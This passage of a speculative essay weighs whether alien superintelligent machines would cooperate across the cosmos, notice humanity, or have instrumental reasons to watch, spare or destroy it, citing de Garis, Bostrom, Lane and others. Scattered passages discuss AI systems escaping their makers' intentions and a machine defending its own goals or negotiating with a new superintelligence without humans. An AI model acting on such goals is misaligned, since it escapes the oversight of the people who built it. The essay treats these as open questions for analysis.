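Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, someone runs it. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and even a very large finite universe probably contains many. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict countless other universes, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies branches of reality in which other civilisations arose. A powerful deity would also count,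 as would superintelligences that humans build in future.

Most of these routes don't require any machines in our galaxy. Bostrom grants that the observable universe may well contain no other civilisation, so the silence that is a problem for de Garis's argument hardly affects Bostrom's. But the host is defined so broadly that we learn little about it from knowing that it exists. Evidence that space is infinite, for example, would not be evidence about what a god or a simulator wants. The host's members also have different powers, since a simulator could intervene here directly, while a civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon could never reach us.

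The important question is whether the members share any rules, which Bostrom calls cosmic norms. He allows for anything from members in conflict, through members that pursue unrelated goals, to a fully unified host. He suggests three ways in which common norms might develop:

- The members might come to want the same things. Perhaps all sufficiently enlightened minds share certain preferences, or advanced societies tend to settle into the same few forms. Perhaps AI systems that escape their makers' intentions nearly always end up with similar goals.
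- Members that can interact physically might develop norms as human societies do.
- Members might model one another and make their own choices depend on what they expect the others to choose.

Only the first and third could work between regions that no signal can connect. The first isn't really coordination, because minds that independently want the same thing don't need to make concessions. The third covers both evidential cooperation and acausal trade. It could also link members indirectly. For example, one member might want a distant creature to behave in a certain way because another member will predict that behaviour and respond to it.

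Bostrom adds that members in conflict might still favour a common rule, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. An arbitrator can intervene on Earth, but no one could enforce a rule between regions that can't affect each other, so the members would have to expect one another to follow it without enforcement.

### Five assumptions

For cosmic norms to guide anyone's behaviour, at least five things must be true, and each of the later ones depends on those before it:

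1. Rationality: advanced minds reason in ways that decision theory and game theory describe reasonably well.
2. Coordination: at least some of them can coordinate over vast distances, with or without contact.
3. Preferences: they have stable preferences about what happens far beyond their own regions.
4. Normativity: some of those preferences give other agents a moral or practical reason to comply.
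5. Discoverability: a superintelligence could find out what the norms require.

The first assumption is less safe than it sounds. Many organisms do well by following simple rules that suit their surroundings, and a population of machines could hold territory for billions of years in the same way, without considering its resemblance to distant minds. But the argument doesn't need every civilisation to be reflective, because even a small proportion of them would be a vast number in a large enough universe.

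Coordination depends on the right ratio of correlations, acceptable decision theories and a compromise that everyone can find. It also depends on what the machines want. A machine that wants only to keep its own reward signal high has nothing to gain from cooperating with one that can never affect that signal. Bostrom discusses such self-regarding goals, and if most superintelligences have them, few could cooperate across the horizon. Those with wider concerns would also have to keep them over very long periods.

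Normativity is harder to assess because the reasons to comply could be of very different kinds. A practical reason requires consequences that affect the agent's interests. For an agent whom no member can reach, those consequences would have to come through correlation or prediction. Bostrom also suggests moral reasons. For example, cosmic norms might be part of what morality is, or the members might know more about morality than we do. He compares us to a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment, who should respect the others' wish to keep the window open even if he is strong enough to close it. The comparison depends on others being present and having expressed a wish, and we don't yet know whether either is true.

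The most serious weakness may be that we don't know what the norms require. Bostrom lists several ways members might share influence, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of usable energy, and extra votes for those that arrived earlier. These would produce very different rules, and nothing we can observe favours one of them. He answers that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out the norms, and so argues that the host may want us to build one. Greater intelligence would help with questions that reasoning can settle, such as the mathematics of bargaining, but it could not replace missing facts about which minds exist and how common each kind is.

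Machines that accept evidential cooperation, care about distant events and think others like them exist would have some reason to avoid needlessly damaging things that other minds commonly value, even if they didn't know every norm those minds share. How much they would give up to do so depends on how strongly their decisions correlate with those of other minds, which nobody can yet estimate. Whether this restraint would protect beings too weak to offer anything in return is a separate question.

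### An order without a network

If all of this worked, the machines would form a cooperative order. It would not be an exchange network, because no information would pass between them, or a merged mind, because machines that reach the same conclusion in different galaxies remain separate.

Evidential cooperation can't give de Garis's artilects the better technology they hope to get from one another, because a machine learns from it only what similar machines probably decide. The machine couldn't read the others' archives, ask them questions or learn any physics from them. De Garis's club with an entrance test would also be impossible, because members couldn't examine applicants or turn them away.

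The members couldn't even confirm that the order existed, because no signal can pass between their regions and each would hear nothing whether everyone cooperated or no one did. In a network, by contrast, a machine that hears nothing for a million years has some reason to think its neighbours are dead or have left. If one member of the order revised its idea of a fair compromise, the others would make the same change only if they reached it independently.

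## Would humans be too primitive to be worth noticing?

Machines that cooperated with one another might still take no interest in humans. De Garis gives three reasons for thinking so in his essay and his book: humans are dull to talk to, they think and speak very slowly, and they are one young species among a great many.

### Rocks, ants and goldfish

In his essay for KurzweilAI, de Garis uses the comparison with a rock only to talk about conversation. In the book, he adds a comparison with the ants we tread on during a forest walk, and says that human survival might be a matter of "supreme indifference" to an artilect.

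The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped develop a kind of neural network long used in speech recognition and translation, gives a reason why superintelligent machines might be indifferent to humans. In BCG's 2017 interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because they can collaborate or compete with them. Just as frogs are interested in other frogs, he says, superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He was talking about machines built on Earth, and he meant to be reassuring.

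He qualified this in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), where he expects AIs to be "super interested in us" until they understand life and civilisation, and to turn to their own kind later. In his Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, from the same year, he also predicts that some AIs will remain fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it.

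The philosopher Susan Schneider suspects that advanced aliens would have no interest in humans. "If they were interested in us, we probably wouldn't be here," she says in Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots* (2014), where she describes a "gut feeling" that their goals are too different from ours for them to want contact. In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*, she cites our lower intelligence, asking who would cross the universe to interact with an ant. In her 2016 essay for Nautilus, she writes only that a truly advanced civilisation "would likely have no interest in us". *Alien minds* (2015), the academic chapter behind the interviews, instead covers how such aliens might think and whether they would be conscious.

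So Schneider offers an intuition and gives two different reasons for it. In the Nautilus essay she also calls it "the height of hubris" to claim we can predict the computing abilities and energy needs of a civilisation millions of years ahead of ours. Its interests must be at least as hard to predict.

Shostak agreed with her in the Motherboard article. Nobody spends much time reading books with a goldfish, he said, but nobody really wants to kill it either. De Garis expects humans to get far less attention than a goldfish gets from an owner who feeds it and changes its water.

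### Dull company

Machine intelligences could find us too dull to contact and still study us, as biologists study ants and geologists study rocks. De Garis mentions that scientists taught chimpanzees sign language and found that they talked mostly about bananas. He means that lesser minds have narrow thoughts, but the example also shows that scientists were interested enough in such minds to teach them. His own "matter anthropologists" come to look at us, although they would find our conversation worse than we find a chimpanzee's.

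*A biotic cosmos demystified?* (2011) argues that humans would be dull to ancient, sophisticated alien civilisations because they "would be unlikely to learn anything from us". That is plausible if it means they already know our physics and mathematics. But the same paper describes a planet with life as a "factory of biological innovation". A visitor could learn a lot by studying such a planet, as an entomologist does by studying ants, even if its inhabitants had nothing to teach.

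Schmidhuber's own research on "artificial curiosity" suggests that what a machine could learn from other beings would be a better test of its interest in them than their similarity to it. In this work, a program devises experiments that will produce data it can learn something new from. Such a machine would lose interest in a peer whose behaviour it could already predict, however intelligent that peer was, and keep studying a bacterium it could still learn from.

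On this view, humans are dull to a machine only if it already understands them. A superintelligence might reach that point quickly, but it might also come to understand its peers quickly. If technology has a limit, old machines have little left to offer one another except their history and art. Humans have those too, in smaller amounts, and even a machine with a perfect knowledge of physics would have to observe Earth to learn what had happened there.

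Machine intelligences could be keenly interested in young civilisations and still have missed ours, because they might not look often. If de Garis's anthropologists came once every three million years, the chance of a visit falling within the 10,000 years since farming began would be about one in 300.

### Slow company

De Garis also suggests that femtolects, which would think a million times as fast as ordinary artilects, might treat us "almost as rocks" because we communicate so slowly. A mind a million times faster than ours would experience a one-second wait for a person's answer as about 12 days.

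That is a short wait compared with those in de Garis's network. The same mind would wait 8.5 million subjective years for an answer from a peer at Proxima Centauri, however quickly the peer thought. An artilect patient enough to seek contact with peers around other stars would also be patient enough to talk to a nearby human.

Nearness helps us only if the machine, or a probe it has sent, is already in the solar system. Our slowness makes little difference if the machine is at another star, because the one second a human takes to think adds almost nothing to a signal delay of years.

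The peer's answer might be worth the wait because it could contain far more information than a human's. Human speech carries roughly 40 bits per second, so someone who talked without a break for 8.5 years would produce about 11 billion bits. A laser link running at a billion bits per second would deliver that in 11 seconds. However, the machine could talk to many people at once. If it held a million conversations and each person took a second to reply, it would receive an answer every subjective second. Much of what they said would be repetitive, so the peer might still have more to offer.

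Our slowness is a disadvantage if the machine has other machines nearby. One 300 kilometres away could reply in what felt like half an hour, and a community of fast machines might find a 12-day wait intolerable. But this affects conversation much more than study. People study glaciers and drifting continents, and a slow subject takes less effort to follow because it needs fewer observations. A machine that looked at Earth once a day would go 2,700 years between looks by its own clock, and would miss little of our history.

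### One case among many

De Garis doubts that an artilect would single us out among so many species, but he also says that artilects are as common as biological species. If so, there is one artilect for every species, and every species would be studied if each artilect chose a different one. Artilects also need not all share his lack of interest in biology. If each of a million artilects had an independent one in a million chance of being interested in species like ours, the chance that at least one was interested would be 63 per cent.

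Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, gives a more careful version. He supposes that every civilisation's technology levels off well short of using all the energy of a star, and that the galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations at about this level, perhaps 100,000. Once a civilisation has found a certain number of similar ones (*N*<sub>ennui</sub>), he argues, finding another is no longer worth the effort. He compares this to habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. Humans have not yet reached that level of technology, so he expects us to be even less interesting, and our ecosystem to resemble those of many other planets.

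But Corbet's explorers are not artilects, and they are not much more advanced than we are. Part of what stops them is fear that their own intelligent probes might turn dangerous. Corbet also doubts that AI will transform the physical world. His argument therefore gives little reason to think that machines trillions of times more capable than their makers would be indifferent to us.

Wandel (2022), in *The Fermi Paradox revisited*, argues that if living planets are common, no civilisation would send a probe to all of them, just as we wouldn't send a mission to every asteroid. It would choose planets that stood out, and Earth would stand out because of its radio signals. These have travelled less than 100 light years, so only a civilisation within about 50 light years could have heard them and had time to reply. With 10,000 civilisations spread evenly across the galaxy, Wandel's formula puts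 the chance that one is that close at about one in 400. He estimates that messages become likely only some 2,000 years after a species starts using radio, or 400 years if there are a million civilisations. We should therefore expect silence even if every machine intelligence in the galaxy wanted to hear from us.

Besides, humans may be unusual. Earth's air contains oxygen and methane in a combination that would not last without life. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) notes that this combination is detectable over large distances and concludes that, if life is rare, Earth must be a "prime target for study". Humans could be unusual even if life is common. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) cites the billions of years that passed before technology appeared on Earth, most of the planet's history, as a reason to suspect that few planets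 with life develop it.

This part of de Garis's argument depends on life being common, but the silence he wants to explain is evidence that life may be rare. Even if life is common, we don't know how many other species are at our stage, which may last only a few centuries.

### Value and cost

Whether a machine would watch us depends on what it stands to gain and what watching costs. It has reason to pay attention if

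*V* + *K* > *C*

*V* is the value of the information, meaning how much better the machine's decisions would turn out, on average, if it knew what there was to see here. *K* is how much it values knowing about us for its own sake. *C* measures the drawbacks of looking, including the energy, materials and computing it would use and the risk it would involve.

If nothing the machine could observe on Earth would change what it does, *V* is zero. If it also has no curiosity, *K* is zero, and it will ignore us however easy it is to look. This is a better case for indifference than de Garis's because it rests on the machine's goals, which could lead a slightly smarter machine to ignore us and a vastly smarter one to take an interest.

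How *V* changes with the number of civilisations depends on what the machine wants to know. If it wants to estimate an average, such as how long species like ours survive, each case adds less than the one before. The uncertainty in an average of *n* cases, measured by its variance, is proportional to 1/*n*, so the *n*th case reduces it by an amount roughly proportional to 1/*n*². If the machine is looking for the strangest species, the chance that the *n*th is stranger than all the earlier ones is 1/*n*, which falls more slowly. If it wants to know what each species is doing, perhaps because any of them might build a rival machine, the value doesn't fall.

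Suppose the first case is worth a trillion times what one look costs:

| What the machine wants to know | Value of the *n*th case, compared with the first | Cases it studies before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| What is typical | 1/*n*² | about a million |
| Which species is the strangest | 1/*n* | about a trillion |
| What each species is doing | the same | it doesn't stop |

The trillion is only an illustration, but the true ratio could be very high because looking may take such a machine almost none of its energy. Wandel estimates that accelerating a one-tonne probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 10^25 ergs. That is about a thousandth of the energy the world produces in a year, not more than 10,000 times as much, as he says. The Sun gives off that much in a few billionths of a second, and in less than five minutes it gives off enough to launch a probe to every star in a galaxy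 of 100 billion. Braking and waste would multiply the energy needed, but a machine that used the power of even one star could still supply it.

Noticing us might not require a probe. Corbet cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet like Earth from up to 650 light years away. If an exchange network already had a relay station near the Sun, as Hippke suggests it might, watching us would take even less effort. De Garis's network would therefore make it easier for its members to watch us.

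Studying humans would also take little of an artilect's computing power. By de Garis's figures, all eight billion human brains together have less than one part in a hundred trillion of the processing speed of a hand-held artilect. An artilect could therefore study us and look for its peers at the same time, though de Garis writes as if it had to choose.

The risk of sending a probe is harder to estimate. It might go wrong, as Corbet fears, or reveal its owner's position to a hostile neighbour. A cautious machine might refuse to send one even if it had energy to spare, though it could still listen.

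To settle whether such machines would find us worth noticing, we would have to know what they want, how many species like ours they have already studied, how much of our behaviour they could predict without looking, and what risks they run by looking. De Garis assumes that a superintelligent machine takes an interest only in minds near its own level, but this doesn't establish any of these things. A wide gap in intelligence probably makes us less useful to talk to, but it also makes us easier to watch, and nobody knows which effect grows faster as the gap widens.

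### Building over an anthill

De Garis's readers might find some comfort in the idea of being ignored, and Schmidhuber intends it to be reassuring. He tells BCG that being smarter than ants does not mean people are going to kill them. He tells The Hindu that we should fear those who share our goals, because they are the ones we might have to fight.

But a builder and a colony of ants share no goals, only a need for the same piece of ground. In the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, from 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking imagines someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it is in the way. In a talk published by TED, the writer Sam Harris similarly says that we sometimes step over ants to avoid hurting them, but when we want to put up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm".

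Hawking and Harris were worried about AI built on Earth. The danger from alien machines would be similar if they came here to build, as Berezin supposes the first interstellar species would. They could harm us without touching the Earth. If their solar collectors inside Earth's orbit blocked a fifth of the sunlight, the average temperature would fall by about 15 °C, and spreading ice would probably make it colder still. Schmidhuber himself predicts in Scientific American that self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond will "transform the solar system".

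Schmidhuber points out that there are still plenty of ants, but ants live in an enormous number of colonies, and builders destroy only some of them. Humanity lives on one planet, so its position is closer to that of a single anthill. He also concedes in The Hindu that humans have exterminated many species without knowing they existed.

Earth has supported life for more than three billion years, which suggests that large-scale builders rarely come here. In Hanson and colleagues' model, our descendants would not meet an expanding civilisation for at least 200 million years. The risk from indifferent aliens is therefore probably small for now. But our survival doesn't show that Schneider is right that interested aliens would have destroyed us. Uninterested builders could also have destroyed us, while observers who wanted to study us would have had a reason to leave us alone.

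Schneider does not think indifference would protect us. She opposes sending powerful signals into space because, as she told UConn Today, even a 1 per cent chance of attracting a harmful superintelligence is too high. In Nautilus she adds that a single hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. Silence might hide us from a hostile machine, but it would not stop an indifferent one from building here. Such a machine would build elsewhere only if it noticed us and had some reason to.

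## What use could a young biological civilisation be to them?

A machine might leave humans alone, or watch them, because they serve some goal of its own. This instrumental interest requires no goodwill. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that any advanced civilisation will try to survive and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. It would have little use for our minerals, since shipping them to another star would take more resources than producing the same things at home. Information takes few resources to send, so Lane expects such a civilisation to want that from us. But a machine that spreads from star to star, as Hester and Berezin describe, could use the Earth's matter where it lies without wanting anything from its people.

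### Knowledge from an independent source

Lane gives the example of Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his coat and socks. On a planet without hooked seeds, perhaps nobody would have thought of it. A civilisation that grew living things to do the work of machines might likewise find many of our mechanical inventions new.

Velcro is not a very convincing example, because a superintelligence that needed a fastener could presumably design one. If a million years is enough to master technology, as Sandberg and colleagues suppose, we would also have little to teach. Lane assumes that technology has no such limit. His case is better for art, music and history, which depend on accidents that no amount of intelligence can reconstruct from the laws of physics.

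If outsiders value what we work out for ourselves, they have a reason not to talk to us. Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, reasoned that fusion-powered ships could travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so the galaxy must be either almost empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. If it is colonised, we may hear nothing because nobody is attempting open contact. Kuiper and Morris thought that a superior civilisation that opened its whole store of knowledge to us "would abort" our further development. The radio astronomer John Ball (1985) quotes this claim with approval in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. A species contacted too early would absorb the galaxy's knowledge and have nothing original to add to it.

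Suppose a machine compares *n* civilisations' answers to the same question, and the errors in any two answers have a correlation of *r*. The average of all the answers is then only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a thousand civilisations and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten independent answers. Sending every civilisation the same encyclopaedia could correlate their errors, and so lose most of what a machine might learn by comparing their answers.

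Accounts differ on how contact would do the damage. Ball thinks we would lose the joy of discovery, because advanced civilisations already know almost everything and need only teach us. In a very speculative talk, *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Gato-Rivera (2005) predicts that people, especially scientists, would lose faith in their ability to make progress and feel "worthless and stupid". But Ball also thinks contact is unlikely to destroy our culture, because two cultures must be fairly close in age to exchange ideas. If he is right, a machine a billion years ahead of us would have to simplify its knowledge deliberately before it could do much harm.

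It could also send a bare greeting instead of an encyclopaedia. That would leave nearly all of mathematics for us to discover, and it could hardly spoil music we have already written. Lane replies that merely knowing about the visitors could deflect our cultural development and make us less unique. That is plausible for religion and politics, but less so for number theory. The argument explains much better why outsiders would withhold their knowledge than why they would not greet us at all.

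The futurist John Smart reaches a similar policy from a stranger premise. His transcension hypothesis is that advanced intelligence, much like de Garis's femtolects, moves into ever smaller and denser places instead of spreading outwards, and ends up in domains resembling black holes. Time passes slowly near a black hole, so a very long wait in the outside universe could seem short there. Smart suggests that civilisations in such places might connect almost instantly and compare their knowledge, which he calls "locally unique, finite and incomplete".

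On this view, the old civilisations ought to keep quiet, because one-way messages would spoil the comparison. A broadcast across thousands of light years pushes its listeners towards the sender's way of thinking, and they can't influence the sender in return as they could in a conversation. If the old civilisations all broadcast, the young ones would become more alike and have less to tell one another later.

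Smart's theory makes it hard to say how much diversity a message would destroy. He expects civilisations to pass through the same predictable stages, as embryos do, while differing in their details. The more they already have in common, the less a message could destroy. He acknowledges that there is little science to prove or disprove his beliefs about life after biology.

These arguments lead to different predictions about when the silence would end. If early contact is the problem, outsiders should get in touch once we have made our own discoveries, though we can't tell from Kuiper and Morris's argument when that would be. In Smart's view, we would meet the others only after we, or our machines, had followed them inwards.

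### Keeping everyone out of the zoo

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), Ball had already suggested that extraterrestrials have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo, which would keep us independent. According to IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, he compared this to our nature reserves and to the isolated peoples we choose not to contact. In a perfect zoo, the animals would not know they had keepers. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found".

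The usual objection is that the ban works only if everyone obeys it at all times. Heppenheimer (1979), in *Toward Distant Suns*, quotes the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who made this objection to every explanation based on alien customs. Even if a hundred civilisations were each 99 per cent certain to keep the ban, the chance that all would is only 37 per cent. Heppenheimer adds that game reserves have poachers, that space is too vast to patrol easily, and that the guards may break the rules themselves. In Gato-Rivera's scenario, members of an advanced civilisation might seek us out for science, entertainment, affection or crime, and the criminals would have no obvious reason to be discreet.

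Heppenheimer also doubts that protecting wildlife would require everyone to stay away. The amino acids in our proteins are nearly all "left-handed" and our sugars "right-handed", apparently by chance. He estimates a three in four chance that visitors would differ from us in at least one of these respects. If so, their animals could not live off ours, and a small settlement would carry little risk of biological invasion. This argument works only if the zoo exists to protect our biology. We would still notice a settlement, and that would ruin our culture's independence.

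In a 2011 model, Thomas Hair proposed that the first civilisation might set the rules for all the others, because it could be alone for a very long time before the second appeared. Forgan's finding that distance tends to break up such an order counts against this. He concludes that a group of civilisations that tries to impose a ban will have significant problems when another group disagrees. Earth might still lie in territory held by a group that opposes contact, which would be enough to keep out visitors from elsewhere.

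Messages would be harder to stop than visitors. A single strong keeper stationed near the Sun could intercept approaching ships, but it would get no advance warning of a radio signal, because no warning can travel faster than the signal itself. To keep messages out, it would have to block or jam transmissions all the time, or control every possible sender within range.

Ian Crawford argues in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that if the galaxy is full of technological civilisations, the most plausible reason we see no evidence of them is that they are deliberately hiding. He describes the choice as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that such civilisations have always been very rare. But he sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rules about hiding, so he concludes that technological civilisations are probably not common.

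The objection is much weaker if the zoo has only one keeper. Ball thought we need to consider only the most advanced civilisations, because they would control the rest. Lane supposes that only one advanced civilisation is active in a region at a time, and that any successor would have the same motives for secrecy. Either assumption makes the zoo more plausible, but is hard to reconcile with de Garis's network of many independent artilects. A loose exchange network could not keep the zoo secret, because any member could reveal it.

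*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* recommends sending the keepers a message. A reply would confirm the hypothesis, but silence would not refute it, because keepers who want us to develop independently have no reason to answer just because we ask.

Crawford describes a test that doesn't depend on the keepers' cooperation. Any spacefaring civilisation would produce debris, and the pressure of starlight would push the smallest specks out of its planetary system. These specks are called "Arkhipov particles", after the researcher who suggested looking for them, and keepers might be unable to stop them from drifting here. Finding micron-sized grains of strange alloys in lunar soil would suggest that spacefaring civilisations had existed, though not that any of them was watching us. Crawford adds that finding many planets rich in life but none with technology would be suspicious,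 though it could also mean that technology rarely evolves.

### Evidence about machines elsewhere

A machine that wants to use the evidential reasoning Oesterheld describes to cooperate with minds it can't contact has to guess what those minds value. Many of them may be machines, whose goals presumably depend on who built them and how. A patient observer could gather evidence about this by watching civilisations like ours, which are just starting to build AI, and seeing what goals the AI ends up with.

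This is an inference from several arguments, and nobody has observed anything like it. Lane makes a similar argument, that studying one civilisation would help outsiders predict others by showing how economies, politics and technology tend to develop. He is thinking of threats and rivals, but the same information would help a machine looking for partners.

The observer might want to know how often makers pass on their own values to their AI systems. It could also test Bostrom's suggestion that AI systems that escape their makers' intentions nearly always end up with similar goals. A few dozen cases might reveal such a pattern, but the observer would need many more if each civilisation produces something different. After watching 300 civilisations without seeing a particular kind of AI, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of civilisations produce that kind. It would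 have to watch three million to lower that limit to one in a million.

A machine intelligence may have little reason to study one more young civilisation. In Treutlein's example, the gain from compromise almost vanished when each type of agent believed that the other was rare. If real bargains are similar, only the common types matter much. A random sample of a thousand civilisations would show the share of each type to within about three percentage points, so the machine would learn very little from another.

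The civilisations a machine intelligence could study would probably not be a random sample. It can watch only those within its reach, and if it is an expanding machine, these exist only because it has spared them. Distant civilisations might develop next to different neighbours, or with none. An unusual civilisation could therefore be more useful to the machine than another typical one, because it would show how far patterns among nearby civilisations apply elsewhere.

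An observer with this purpose should avoid contact until the civilisation has built its AI and the AI's goals are clear. People who knew aliens were watching might build a different kind of AI, perhaps to defend themselves or to impress the visitors, and the observer would learn less from it about civilisations that had never met another.

The observer could also simulate such civilisations. Bostrom expects advanced members of the cosmic host to be able to simulate vast numbers of human-like histories. A machine could vary the biology, the politics or the order of inventions, and record which AI systems emerged each time. If machines do this often, some civilisations that believe themselves to be young and biological are simulated, and ours could be one of them. We should expect silence in that case too, since Bostrom notes that a simulation's purpose might require the simulator not to interfere.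 Once the simulated AI's goals were clear, the simulator might have no reason to keep the simulation running.

### The years before we build a rival

Humans may also matter because they are about to build a superintelligence, which could become a rival or partner to older machines, or join whatever order those machines have formed. Bostrom observes that a lower-level civilisation might create a superintelligence that joins the cosmic host, which could bring its makers within the host's reach for the first time.

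Such interest could focus on the short period before the superintelligence exists. At that stage, its goals still depend on its human makers' decisions, and they couldn't detect or resist outside influence by a much more advanced machine. Once it exists, it could protect its goals and defend itself. In a related point about cosmic norms, Bostrom suggests that the host might prefer us to leave most decisions to our better-informed successors, but that our decisions now could matter to it if those successors might not be inclined to follow its norms.

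An older machine that wanted to stop a new one, or to agree on a border with it, might also have reason to act early, while the new machine was still on one planet. If the new machine spread in all directions at half the speed of light, in a thousand years it would reach everything within 500 light years, which is a million stars or more.

Very few machines could make use of this period. If it lasts 150 years from the first radio signals, a machine that learned of us from those signals could get a message back in time only if it was within 75 light years. A probe would be far too slow unless it was already here or on its way. In one strategy that Lane outlines, a civilisation near the centre of the galaxy sends out self-copying probes at an average of 1 per cent of the speed of light, and within about five million years each probe is watching a region 100 light years in radius. (He starts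 with 50 probes that each launch ten more, and says that three rounds of copying would be enough. That gives only about 50,000 new probes in the last round, while even a flat galaxy would need some 250,000, so it would take at least four.)

An inspector would need 10,000 years to reach a planet at the edge of a probe's region. Lane therefore suggests sending inspectors before technology appears, perhaps when there are signs of farming. An inspector that left from 100 light years away soon after farming began on Earth would be arriving about now.

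Lane expects the inspector to turn hostile in the end. It would first judge how dangerous the planet was, then collect information secretly for as long as that was safe. He thinks AI could make our technology advance explosively, so the danger we pose would eventually outweigh the value of what we know, and "the threat would be terminated".

This depends on his assumption that technology has no limit, so that even the oldest machine can't be sure a newcomer won't overtake it. If there is a limit and the old machine has reached it, a superintelligence on one planet would be a weak opponent for a long time. As Dam and Korhonen point out, the inspector would also have to consider whether any unseen party would punish an attack. Killing the humans might also achieve little if their AI survived.

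Lane thinks somebody is probably already watching from on or near the Earth, and takes this to support the idea that some unexplained objects in our skies are extraterrestrial. Crawford sees no logical connection between such sightings and aliens, and no persuasive evidence for one. He adds that visits today would imply a galaxy crowded with technology, for which there is no other support. Lane answers that good spies leave no proof, which means few observations could count against his hypothesis. But if humans built a superintelligence and it began to spread without anyone interfering, that would count heavily against it.

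A machine that wanted a partner or a recruit might try to influence us now, while our AI's goals are still unsettled, through relay nodes like the ones John Gertz proposed. A machine that wanted us as uncontaminated evidence about AI would avoid any contact, so the same few decades could attract both interference and strict silence. The lack of any message so far is slight evidence against an eager recruiter nearby, but not against a patient one, because the best time to negotiate may be after the superintelligence exists. The new machine could understand the offer and keep its side of a bargain, and the recruiter would never have to speak to a human.

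### Interest at second hand

Humans could matter even to a machine that wants neither our knowledge nor our AI, because of the indirect links Bostrom describes between members of the cosmic host. For example, machine A might care what another powerful mind, B, does, and B might act on its predictions about creatures like us.

For example, suppose B is deciding whether to spare weak species in its own region, and is more inclined to spare them if it expects young civilisations to treat weaker creatures well. Suppose also that A values B sparing them at 1,000 units. If our good behaviour made B one percentage point more likely to spare them, that behaviour would be worth 10 units to A.

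A machine intelligence could act on this without visiting us. Bostrom suggests that members of the host might reward actors they can't reach if they predict that those actors will behave in the right way. They would do so by changing something in their own regions that the actors care about. The actors would have to work out that the reward was on offer, and nobody has shown that humans can do that reliably.

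A direct approach might defeat A's purpose. If A pressed us to behave well, a good predictor would foresee the pressure, and B might learn only that young civilisations behave well when something powerful is pressuring them. If B cares about how we act when we are free to choose, A should leave us free. So if the indirect case is right, we should expect no contact.

The weakness of the case is that four things must be true at once: B exists, B predicts us accurately, B responds to the prediction, and A knows which response to expect. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. A third mind might also respond in the opposite way and cancel the effect. If B bases its decision on a million young civilisations, our conduct would barely change its estimate unless the others tend to act as we do.

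### Copies, records and repeats

Even a machine that needs information about creatures like us might not need us to provide it, because it could run simulations instead. By de Garis's figures, a hand-held artilect simulating only what happens in brains could run 10,000 years of a world with today's population in about 2.5 milliseconds. Simulating the weather, the oceans and every microbe in detail would take far more computing, and nobody knows how to build the hardware he describes. Still, if an artilect prefers the real Earth to a simulation, a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason.

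A machine might still need real civilisations to check its simulations. If it misunderstood how minds like ours form their values, it could repeat the mistake in every simulation. A few real cases could expose the error, and after that it would have less need for others. Simulations also produce histories like ours rather than our actual history, so a machine could use them to learn what kinds of AI tend to arise, but not to find out what happened on Earth.

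A machine that had copied our libraries, genomes and brains would have most of what we could tell it about the past, whether or not we were still alive. Hippke estimates that the contents of every human brain would fit into less than a kilogram of molecular storage. These records would not include our future discoveries. Lane compares a civilisation to a well that keeps producing, and points out that Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees for 60 years, while a two-thousand-year study might seem brief to an old civilisation. But a machine with good enough copies of our brains could run them to get new music and mathematics. It would need living humans only if it cared about what we actually go on to do, not just what people like us might do.

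An additional civilisation is also worth less if it repeats what others have done, and for inventions its value can fall steeply. Suppose there is a fixed stock of possible ideas, and each civilisation independently discovers a random 1 per cent of them. After a hundred civilisations, the next one adds about 37 per cent as many new ideas as the first did, and after a thousand, about 0.004 per cent as many. Art may be an exception, since there is no obvious limit to the number of possible symphonies, although a machine could still tire of them.

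### Which uses require us to survive

These alternatives don't affect all the uses equally.

| What the machine wants | Would our data be enough? | How long it has a reason to keep us alive | Contact to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our original knowledge | for past work, yes | while we produce things it can't get from copies | none, or only after we have developed further |
| Evidence about the goals of AI | yes, once our AI's goals are clear | until then | none before then |
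| To stop a rival | no, it would have to act | only while we seem harmless | secret watching, then attack |
| A partner or recruit | no | until our superintelligence can act for itself | possibly before it is built, or only with the machine |
| To affect how another mind responds to us | no, our real choices matter | while we have relevant choices to make | none |

Only the interest in original knowledge, and perhaps the indirect case, could give a machine a lasting reason to keep humans alive. The other reasons end when our AI is finished, or become reasons to act against us before then. The new AI might have its own reasons to spare us, such as a reward from elsewhere, but that is a separate question.

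Ball takes some comfort in our survival. He writes that if someone could squash us like a bug and hasn't, either we are more valuable to them alive or we are at least not much of a nuisance. But a machine could also have spared us because it hasn't finished studying us or because it fears a third party, and either reason could cease to apply.

A machine with a lasting use for humanity might not protect individual people. Gato-Rivera guesses that a benevolent civilisation might secretly shield us from large meteorites, nuclear accidents and the worst earthquakes. A civilisation that only wanted to observe an independent species might deflect an asteroid, because the impact would end the study. It would have less reason to stop a famine or a war that some of us would survive, because it would want to see how we responded.

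## Would they care about humans for our own sake?

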